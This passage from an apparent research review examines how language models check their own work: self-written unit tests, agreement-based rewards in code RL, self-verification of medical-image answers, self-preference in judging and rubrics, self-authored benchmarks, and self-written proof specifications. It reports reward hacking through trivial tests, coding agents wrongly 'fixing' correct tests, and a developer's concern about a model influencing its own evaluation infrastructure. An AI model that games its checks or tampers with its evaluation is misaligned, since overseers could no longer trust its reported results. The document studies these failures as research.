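In one task, a function had to report whether all the numbers in a list were below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly counted a number equal to the threshold as below it, a mistake similar to the one in the free-delivery program. These programs passed 226 tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218. Counting tests alone would have selected the wrong group, but multiplying the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they passed gives the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

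With code-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study, the method solved 65.8% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 47.0% for a program picked at random. Grouping programs by their outputs, without the expected results, solved 55.1%. So the expected results accounted for more than half the gain, even though the same model had written them.

The method failed on a task where the sort order depended on whether the sum of a list's first and last values was odd or even. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests, for a score of 3 × 158 = 474. The correct group would have won if there had been one fewer wrong program.

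Such failures were common with a weaker model, code-cushman-001. On 53 of the 164 problems, it wrote at least one correct program but the top group was wrong. Chen and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

### When most programs share a misreading

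Suppose a model writes 100 delivery programs and ten tests, and each test checks an order of exactly 50. Sixty of the programs and seven of the tests are based on misreading the rule as "more than 50".

| Reading of the threshold | Programs | Tests they pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 (wrong) | 60 | 7 | 420 |
| At least 50 (right) | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The wrong group wins easily. Adding ten tests for orders of 80 and 20, which all the programs pass, would still leave it ahead by 1,020 to 520. A larger sample wouldn't help either. With 1,000 programs and 100 tests in the same proportions, the wrong group would win by 42,000 to 12,000. The correct group wins only if more than six of the ten original tests are right, because the correct tests have to outweigh the majority of wrong programs.

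Separate sessions wouldn't prevent this, since the same description can mislead the model in each of them.

### Using agreement to filter tests

Taherkhani and colleagues use a similar score in the filter mentioned earlier, which discards tests that disagree with sample programs. The model writes several programs, then questions and revises each one. The method groups the programs as CodeT does, but multiplies the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs, so that a large group of mediocre programs counts for less. It then takes a program from the top group as the reference and discards every test that this program fails.

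The filter performed well for a method that has no access to a correct program. It raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points, reaching the range of 84% to 91% given earlier. It kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and the tests' ability to catch small planted faults fell by at most two points.

Taking the square root wouldn't have prevented either of the failures above. The wrong group would still win by 54 to 19 in the delivery example and by 276.0 to 273.7 in the sorting task. Once a wrong program becomes the reference, the filter removes correct tests instead of wrong ones. In the delivery example, it would keep the seven wrong tests and discard the three right ones.

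Taherkhani and colleagues argue that a test that requires behavior nobody asked for will probably fail on carefully revised code. This is plausible for a stray mistake in one test, but less convincing when the model has misunderstood the task, because the questions it asks itself about the code come from the same misunderstanding. Their own results fit this. Removing the self-questioning step made the method discard more valid tests but hardly changed the share of wrong tests among those it kept.

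### When agreement is evidence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when more self-written tests help. They consider a simpler rule that picks the program that passes the most tests, and assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Let *p* be the share of tests that are right, *g* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *h* the chance that it passes a wrong test. Then

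```
μ = p·(1 − g) − (1 − p)·h
```

The first term is how often a test favours the correct program over the wrong one, and the second is how often it does the opposite. Adding tests makes the correct program increasingly certain to beat the wrong one if μ is positive, and increasingly certain to lose if μ is negative.

| Situation | *p* | *g* | *h* | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tests share the program's misreading | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |
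| Wrong tests contain unrelated mistakes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.23 |
| Tests are mostly right but very easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.005 |

The first row is the delivery example. The second has just as many wrong tests, but they rarely agree with the wrong program, so a large enough set of tests will still identify the correct one. In the third row, 90% of the tests are right, but selecting by agreement is slightly worse than choosing at random. Whether agreement is evidence therefore depends on both the accuracy of the tests and how often wrong tests match wrong programs.

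Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give a stricter condition that guarantees the same result. Tests must expose each wrong program more often than they are wrong themselves. Both results apply to a single problem and assume that its tests are drawn independently. A model can meet the condition on most problems, and gain accuracy on average, but not meet it on the problems it misunderstands.

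The passes and failures alone can't show which kind of problem one has. In the delivery example, the results would be the same if the shop had wanted "more than 50" and the 60 programs had been right. No scoring rule based only on those results can distinguish the two cases, but one trusted test for an order of 50 can.

Xu and colleagues found that a model chose better answers when it used trusted tests along with its own. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 5.63% of a set of contest problems with a single attempt. Choosing among 16 attempts with its own tests raised this to only 5.78%, but adding the public tests supplied with the problems raised it to 13.91%. On a second set, the model's own tests raised accuracy from 14.38% to 22.00%, and adding the public tests raised it to 30.09%.

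Selecting answers with bad tests can also lower accuracy. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B's own tests to rank its programs, and accuracy on the MBPP exercises fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

### Training with trusted tests behind the reward

In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several programs for each problem, each program receives a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward usually comes from tests that people wrote or checked. Good tests are scarce, so several groups have trained models to write them at the same time as the code.

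CURE, a method by Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses one model to write both programs and tests. As a coder, the model earns a reward for each trusted test its program passes. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. As a tester, the model earns a reward for rejecting wrong programs, provided its test accepts all the correct ones. If the test rejects a correct program, the model loses points for every wrong program it accepts.

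Wang and colleagues correctly describe this as training without any ground-truth code. But *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that the training still relies on reference information, because the trusted tests are used to compute both rewards. After training, two models wrote correct programs 5.3 percentage points more often on average, and correct tests 37.8 points more often.

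Xu and colleagues also protect the coder's reward by scoring programs only with the tests supplied with each problem. In the first stage of training, the tester earns a reward when its test agrees with a known correct solution. In the second, the test must also expose a wrong program the model recently wrote. They found that starting with the second stage gave a small model almost no rewards to learn from. With both stages, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the first set of contest problems rose from 5.63% to 12.31% for a single attempt, and to 20.52% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 attempts.

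*ExecCritic* (2026) extends this approach to repairing faults in whole projects. A test receives no reward unless it fails on one reference version of the project and passes on another. If it meets this condition, its reward depends on how well it separates correct repairs from incorrect ones.

In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the coder and tester are separate models that start out identical. The coder gets more reward for passing tests, and the tester gets more for writing valid tests that the code fails. If a test has the wrong expected result, the training program replaces that result with the output of a known correct solution. This makes it safe to show the tester the code, because the tester's misreadings can't affect the coder's reward.

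The Code-A1 experiments also include a direct comparison with human-written tests. The figures are average accuracy on three sets of programming tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Human-written tests | One model writes both | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

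The differences between the three kinds of training are small compared with the gain from training at all. Generated tests can evidently replace human-written ones when a correct solution supplies the expected results. Another run supports this reading: the tester wrote only inputs, the solution supplied every expected result, and the smallest coder did almost as well (56.59%).

Wang, Yang and colleagues similarly report that when they used a tester already trained with CURE to reward a different model, that model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The tester had itself learned from trusted tests, so the method still relied on outside information from the tester's training, although they call it label-free.

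### Training on agreement alone

If the reward isn't based on a trusted test or solution, training can make a shared error more common. In the delivery example, training rewards the 60 wrong programs and not the 40 correct ones. Suppose the next round produces 70 wrong programs and eight wrong tests. The scores are now 560 and 60, so the wrong group wins by a larger margin and the error spreads further. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), which rewards programs for giving the most common output, acknowledges that a wrong program can score highly when many candidates share a bug.

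Even so, such training has worked better than one might expect from this argument. Lin, Shen and colleagues' Sol-Ver method had Llama 3.1 8B write the problems, programs and tests. When a program passed all the tests for a problem, the method treated the program and the tests as correct and trained the model on both. It also used programs that failed those tests, and expected results that it had rejected, as examples of what to avoid.

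After three rounds, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The model's expected results also became more accurate, and its tests accepted fewer wrong programs (down from 12.8% to 9.6% on MBPP). However, those wrong programs came from the model before training, so the measurement doesn't show whether the tests catch the mistakes that the trained model still makes.

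Requiring programs to pass every test seems to have been important. In the first round, only 45% of the problems had such a program. When Lin and colleagues accepted programs that passed only some of their tests, the training data doubled, but accuracy on MBPP fell to 36.0%, lower than before any training.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without trusted information. One model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and a *selector*, such as CodeT's scoring rule, picks a group of programs. Programs in the group get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A test gets a reward if a program from the group passes it, and a larger one if it also catches small faults planted in that program.

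The table gives average accuracy on several sets of programming problems. Where it shows a range, the result depended on the selector or, in the third column, on when the model wrote the tests.

| Model | Before training | Only the coder trained | Coder and tester trained | With ten labelled problems | Trusted tests and solutions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0% | 16.6–17.1% | 18.8–20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
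| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 29.6–30.3% | 33.5–34.6% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7% | 31.1–32.9% | 35.1–39.8% | 42.2% | 43.2% |

Training only the coder on self-written tests made every model worse, some slightly and others clearly. Training the tester as well made them all better, still without trusted information. Adding the ten labelled problems, which have known solutions and tests, closed most of the remaining gap to full supervision.

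Differences of two or three points may be noise. One selector reached 39.8% with no labelled problems and 37.1% when ten labelled problems supplied extra rewards. The gain the table shows from ten labelled problems comes from a selector that also used them to adjust its settings before each training step.

The adjustment is meant to address what Fan and colleagues call *selector drift*. A selector's scoring rule contains fixed assumptions, such as that most tests are reliable, while the coder and tester keep changing. The team measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests on 300 training problems. This share fluctuated and sometimes rose during training with fixed selectors, but stayed lower with the adjusted selector.

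ZeroCoder also drops problems on which the programs and tests disagree too little. This removes any task that every program and test misreads in the same way, but it would keep the delivery example, where a correct minority disagrees with the majority and loses.

### Whether the tests become easier or wrong

A tester can earn a reward for agreement by writing tests that almost anything passes, or in the extreme case, a test that asserts only that true is true. When Fan and colleagues removed the reward for catching planted faults, the largest model's average accuracy after training was 35.3% instead of 42.2%, barely above its accuracy before training.

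Trusted information doesn't prevent this by itself. In a CURE experiment that rewarded tests only for accepting all correct programs, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the right tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With the full reward, these figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. The second figure in each pair is *h* in the formula above, the closest any of these studies comes to measuring shared error directly. Similarly, when Code-A1 rewarded the tester only for valid tests, the tester wrote trivial ones and the coder earned high rewards without learning much.

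Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that the incentive to write easy tests is strongest when one model writes both the code and the tests and can see the code, because easy tests then raise its reward for coding. This is reasonable, but in their single-model experiment the model can't see the code when it writes the tests, so the experiment doesn't measure this effect.

Tests can also become harder and less accurate at the same time. The table shows how the largest ZeroCoder model's tests changed on LiveCodeBench.

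| Selector used in training | Tests that were right | Planted faults caught per test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.4% | 6.2% |
| Most tests passed | 74.1% | 18.9% |
| CodeT | 91.3% | 15.2% |
| Bayesian, first setting | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Bayesian, second setting | 68.4% | 20.1% |
| Bayesian, adjusted on ten labelled problems | 85.8% | 18.0% |

With three of the four fixed selectors, the tests caught about three times as many planted faults, but the share of wrong tests rose from 16% to between 25% and 32%. On MBPP, however, the same model's tests stayed about as accurate as before, and the smallest model's tests became far more accurate on both sets of problems.

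The reward for catching planted faults can favour a wrong test, because the fault-planting tool plants faults in whichever program the selector picked. Suppose the selector picked the delivery program with "greater than 50", and the tool changes this to "greater than or equal to", which happens to correct the program. The test that wrongly expects a charge of 5 for an order of 50 passes on the picked program and fails on the corrected one, so it earns the full reward for that fault.

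In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model invents formal specifications and earns rewards for programs that a verifier proves correct. A strange specification does little harm in this training, because the model still gets practice from it. But when a user has a requirement in mind, a program that meets a different specification is a failure.

The models trained with CURE, Sol-Ver, Code-A1, ZeroCoder and Xu and colleagues' method had at most 14 billion parameters and worked on short exercises and contest problems, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models. Anyone who trains on self-written tests should set aside some problems with trusted answers and never use them for rewards. They can then regularly measure how many selected programs are correct, how many tests are right, and how many wrong programs the tests accept. The wrong programs should come from the latest version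 of the model, since its mistakes change as it learns. If the training reward keeps rising but accuracy on the trusted problems doesn't, the programs and tests may be sharing the same mistakes more often.

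## Asking a model to judge its own work

People can't run a diagnosis or a proof written in ordinary language as they would a program, so they often check it by asking a language model whether it is correct. If the same model wrote the answer, this is self-verification. Unlike writing a test, giving a verdict doesn't make the model commit to an expected result, so the verdict's value depends on what the model does after reading the answer.

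### When checking is easier than solving

Finding a root of x³ − 7x − 6 = 0 takes searching or factorising, but checking a proposed root takes a single substitution. Substituting 3 gives 27 − 21 − 6 = 0, so 3 is a root, while substituting 2 gives 8 − 14 − 6 = −12, so 2 isn't. The substitution also uses different steps from the solution, so a mistake in the factorising can't affect the check.

Substituting an answer back into an equation is a useful check only if the equation is right. Suppose a coat costs 60 after a 20% discount and a customer asks for the original price. A model that wrongly adds 20% to the sale price will write x = 60 × 1.2 and get 72, and substituting 72 into that equation will confirm it. Taking 20% off 72, as the shop would, gives 57.60 instead of 60, which reveals the mistake.

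Many questions have no such shortcut, so checking an answer means solving the problem again with an answer already in view. To check that a photograph shows 14 birds, someone has to count the birds. To check what the free-delivery program should charge for an order of 50, a model has to interpret the shop's requirement again, and may misread it the same way.

### How often models accept their own wrong answers

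In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that can read both images and text on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions. In a new session, the same model then saw the image, the question and the answer it had given, and judged whether that answer was correct.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The published averages imply that they accepted their correct answers not much more often, about 81% of the time. In a sample the researchers used for a later experiment, about 41% of the first answers were correct. With these figures, an accepted answer has only a 45% chance of being correct, by Bayes' theorem.

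Jin and colleagues tested whether verifiers favor their own wrong answers or are equally lenient with everyone's. They had all six models judge all six models' wrong answers, without saying who had written them, and collected 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting statistically for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing, they found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

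These are ratios of odds, not of percentages. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 78% of its own under the smallest effect and 93% under the largest.

Part of this is a general preference for their own answers, since the models also accepted their own correct answers more readily than other models' correct ones. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, though the difference was not clear for most individual models. The experiments don't establish why, but one possibility is that a model's wrong answers are ones it gave because it finds them plausible.

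### Solving the problem a second time

A natural remedy is to hide the proposed answer, have the model solve the problem again, and compare the two results. Jin and colleagues tried this on questions that the models had got wrong. In 79.0% of cases, the second answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Only 8.3% of the second answers were correct.

Hiding the answer keeps it from swaying the model, but the model still has to find the same detail in the same image. When solving the problem again was the only check, about 90% of wrong answers passed, which is worse than asking the model for a verdict.

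Showing the models the relevant part of the image didn't reliably improve their judgement either. In 194 cases where the dataset marked that part, the researchers outlined it or cropped the image to it. The models then accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, but didn't get detectably better at telling them apart.

Another experiment suggests that the models lacked relevant information. They had to judge whether a marked region lay in, say, the left or right half of an image. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when told the region's vertical position, and 57% when told its horizontal position. Both facts were true, but only the horizontal position was relevant to the question. Even with that information, the models did poorly, partly because they sometimes gave no usable verdict.

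### How a wrong verdict blocks correction

Some systems pass the verifier's verdict back to the model and ask it to revise its answer. This can help if the verifier rejects a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer, the model receives confirmation of its mistake, often with an explanation, and has less reason to look for another answer. The next verifier then checks the same mistake and may also accept it.

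Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. Average accuracy over all answers fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the models also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict.

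### Contrast, measure and bind

The proposed alternative, MirageCheck, tries to give the verifier something closer to a substitution. It rechecks only answers the model has already accepted, such as a statement that a scan shows fluid around the left lung.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says that the fluid is around the right lung.
2. In the *contrast* step, the model sees both answers but not the scan. It writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "On which side of the chest is the fluid?"
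3. In the *measure* step, a new session sees the scan and this question, but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. In the *bind* step, another session sees the observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It chooses the answer that the observation supports.
5. The system keeps its acceptance only if this is the original answer.

The second answer is used to decide what to look for, not as a vote against the first. The last column of the table gives the result of applying Bayes' theorem to the average rates, again assuming that 41% of answers are correct at the start. The middle row shows the strongest alternative the researchers tested, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer.

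| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict | 71% | 81% | 45% |
| Describe the image first | 59% | 74% | 47% |
| Contrast, measure and bind | 45% | 64% | 50% |

The procedure reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the strongest alternative, or by 19.4 points according to another set of averages in the same paper. It also rejected more correct answers, and about half of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

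The improvement doesn't seem to come just from using more computation. The procedure takes about nine requests per answer, so on two of the datasets the researchers also tried a majority vote among nine ordinary verdicts. Of the wrong answers on which every method they compared gave a usable verdict, the vote accepted 76% and the procedure accepted 56%.

In the five-round loop, the new procedure kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. The feedback no longer lowered accuracy, but the loop still wasn't useful for correcting errors.

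The models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions were hard for them. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. The 71% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a leading model on ordinary work.

Looking for a deciding observation could be useful more widely, although Jin and colleagues tested it only on images. For the delivery program, the deciding question is what the shop charges for an order of exactly 50. A new session can try to answer that question from the requirement alone.

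### Stronger models and harder proofs

Mathematical proofs can test stronger models because a verifier can examine each step separately. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. People with mathematical training spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

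The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5% between its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. Weaker models rarely rejected anything. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 21% of wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and GPT-4.1 about 86%. In one case, a smaller model accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

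Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the percentages are out of date. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally also better at finding mistakes in solutions to them, and that pattern is more likely to last.

Models were not always worse at checking their own work than at checking another model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch. Some of a model's apparent leniency towards its own work may therefore arise because the errors are subtle. However, Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%).

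Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because on most problems each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a model that accepts every step judges the same share correctly as it wrote correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones, which it can do while still missing most of the mistakes.

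Letting a verifier reason for longer helped more than collecting more verdicts. With longer reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 on a score that combines accuracy on correct and wrong steps. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single one, as would be expected if the verdicts share most of their errors.

Two earlier papers, both from 2023, reported more discouraging results: *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and co-authors, and *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, by Kaya Stechly and co-authors. Pandit and colleagues cite both as evidence that models had difficulty correcting their own mistakes on hard reasoning problems. The papers are now mainly of historical interest, since models can clearly catch some of their errors.

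### How a model can notice its own error

A model can reject an answer it has just given, even though it didn't give a better one the first time. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this with human memory. A person may be unable to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model produces an answer one piece at a time, but can afterwards assess how well the whole answer fits the question.

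In a test on 7,227 general-knowledge questions, Gemma 3 27B answered each question, judged its own answer, and then answered again. Its rejections were much more informative than its approvals. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were correct, about 82% of the answers it endorsed were correct, compared with only 16% of those it rejected.

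The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When the model recognised an error, it changed its answer 97% of the time, but it also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time, so recognising an error evidently didn't mean the model could fix it.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer. Given two wrong answers, one that the model would later reject and one that it would endorse, the classifier identified the rejected one about 96% of the time. Predictions based on outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence, were correct about 72% of the time.

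This shows that the model had largely formed its judgement before anyone asked for it. The judgement could still be wrong, because the classifier was predicting the model's verdict, and the model endorsed most of its own errors. The classifier was much less accurate when it used the same internal activity to predict which changes would succeed. It was right about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

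The signal could still help a developer decide when a second attempt is worthwhile. Someone who can only use a model through a chat window can't read its internal activity and has to rely on its verdict, which is less informative.

### Training models to check themselves

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach it to check its solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each model for correct solutions and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

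In the plotted example, training the smallest model to solve problems made it better at solving them but not at judging its own solutions. Training it to judge improved both skills. Across six sets of problems, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and wrote shorter solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge |
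|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues also had the models judge another model's solutions. Training to judge raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve had almost no effect. The largest model's accuracy was nearly the same after either kind of training, at 69.5% and 68.8%. The gap between solving and judging may therefore be smaller in larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

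This training isn't circular, because the rewards for judging are based on known correct answers. The researchers also gave the models equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so approving everything would earn only half the possible reward.

The training data excluded problems for which all the model's sampled solutions were wrong, because these taught it little. That is sensible for training, but it leaves out the problems a model consistently misunderstands, where self-verification is most likely to fail. Any improvement in judgement on the remaining problems may not carry over to these.

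### Ranking its own answers higher

Models also judge by ranking several answers instead of deciding whether a particular one is acceptable. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rank its own answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

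How often a judge prefers its own answers is a poor measure of its bias in their favor. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Claude the best model overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, yet still placed it 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

Hiding the authors' names made little difference. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias shrank by about 0.09 positions. The judges are probably responding to qualities of the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence they use.

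The other judges can also be wrong, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. The study therefore shows that models disagree with other judges about their own work, but not how often the models are wrong about it.

A model can favor its own answers in rankings without being too lenient when it decides whether to accept them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. With a fixed passing score, Terra might reject more of its own answers than another judge would. It therefore makes sense to test a judge on the kind of decision it will be used to make.

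Self-preference also appears in models that handle both images and text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in every such judge it tested, though GPT-4o had relatively little. Models based on Qwen mostly favoured one another as well.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* breaks the judgement into separate criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas" or "the answer advises the patient to see a doctor". The judge marks each one as met or not met. This leaves less room for general impressions, so one might expect it to remove self-preference.

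Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that giving a model a rubric doesn't stop it from favoring its own work. They first used criteria that a computer can check exactly, so they knew when a judge was wrong. Some were simple instructions about the form of a text. Others came from programming tests, where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass.

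On the programming criteria, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to excuse a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. It was still an accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because it rarely excused anyone's failures, excusing even a modest number of its own could produce a very high ratio. GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot, but when the researchers grouped the programs by how difficult they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where they could measure it.

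Qwen 3 235B did not show the bias on the programming criteria. On the simple instructions, most of the twelve judges favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

Pombal and colleagues also compared each judge with the majority verdict of five models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. A difference of several points can easily change the ranking of closely matched models. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

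People or existing tests supplied all these criteria, so the results measure only how fairly a model *applies* a rubric. If the model also writes the rubric, its misunderstanding of the requirement can become one of the criteria, as it did in the wrong delivery test. Even an impartial judge will then apply that criterion, so changing the judge can't solve the problem, and someone has to check the criteria against the requirement.

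### Benchmarks that favour their author

Models now also create whole benchmarks, writing the questions and scoring the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo to be translated into English. All three models translated the texts, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

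| Model | On Gemini's benchmark | On GPT's benchmark | On Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the benchmark it had written, so someone choosing a translation model would get a different answer depending on which benchmark they used.

Xu and colleagues replaced the scoring model with an independent measure of translation quality to separate the effect of writing the texts from that of scoring. Models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on texts they had written than on other models' texts. When the models also did the scoring, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

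A benchmark can favour the model that wrote it even if the scoring is fair. When a model had to supply a translation along with each text, it tended to write texts that it could translate well. Without that requirement, its texts still repeated its own habits of wording, which it handled better than its competitors did. In the two languages the researchers examined most closely, 22% of Gemini's texts contained long stretches of repetition. Asking for varied topics and styles didn't prevent this, but selecting more varied texts afterwards reduced the bias somewhat.

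The effect is probably larger here than in most uses, because the models don't write these languages well. In widely used languages, all three translated almost perfectly, which left little difference to measure. But Xu and colleagues found a similar bias on open-ended chat prompts. They think it's reasonable to use a leading model's benchmark to compare much weaker models, where the gap in quality is larger than the bias.

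*Silencer* (2025) found that benchmarks can favour the model that wrote them, for several reasons related to how the questions and answers are written. Having another model do the scoring is therefore only a partial remedy. The questions should come from real users or from people who know what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Models in their developers' own evaluations

AI companies also use their models to help evaluate those same models. In February, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the card, reports that Anthropic acknowledged there that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. The critique quotes the company's concern that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure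 designed to measure its capabilities".

That concern is about a model that interferes with its evaluation on purpose, but a model could do similar damage by mistakenly "fixing" a correct scoring program, as coding agents sometimes do with tests. The critique gives no evidence that this happened with Opus 4.6.

*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* points out that the models Anthropic used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were evaluating, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that this doesn't show Opus 4.8 to be unsafe, only that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify.

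Developers could make such evaluations easier to trust by stating which models wrote the tasks, changed the scoring software and graded the results. People could then regrade a random sample of results, including ones the model had passed, and examine every change the model made to its own scoring.

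## Letting a model write the formal specification

A formal proof can share the weaknesses of tests and verdicts, because the model that wrote the code often writes the specification too. A *proof checker*, a program that follows fixed logical rules, decides whether the proof is valid. But a valid proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

### What a proof establishes

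Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and a model writes this:

```
def maximum(nums):
    largest = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > largest:
            largest = n
    return largest
```

The function correctly returns 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. For [−5, −3], it returns 0 instead of the largest number, −3, because the search starts from 0.

To prove something about the function, the model has to give it a contract. The *precondition* describes the inputs the function must handle, here any list with at least one number. The *postcondition* describes what must be true of the result. Dafny (a programming language with its own verifier), Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Frama-C (for C) turn the code and the contract into logical formulas, which a solver then tries to prove. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the program, a successful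 proof establishes that

```
for every input x: if P(x) is true and C finishes, then Q(x, C(x)) is true
```

The user's request appears nowhere in this formula. A model can therefore get a proof for the faulty function by choosing a suitable postcondition.

| Postcondition | Allowed for [5, 3, 7] | Allowed for [−5, −3] | Proof for the faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list and no number in the list is larger | 7 | −3 | Fails |
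| None | Anything | Anything | Succeeds |
| The result is not negative | 0 or any positive number | 0 or any positive number | Succeeds |
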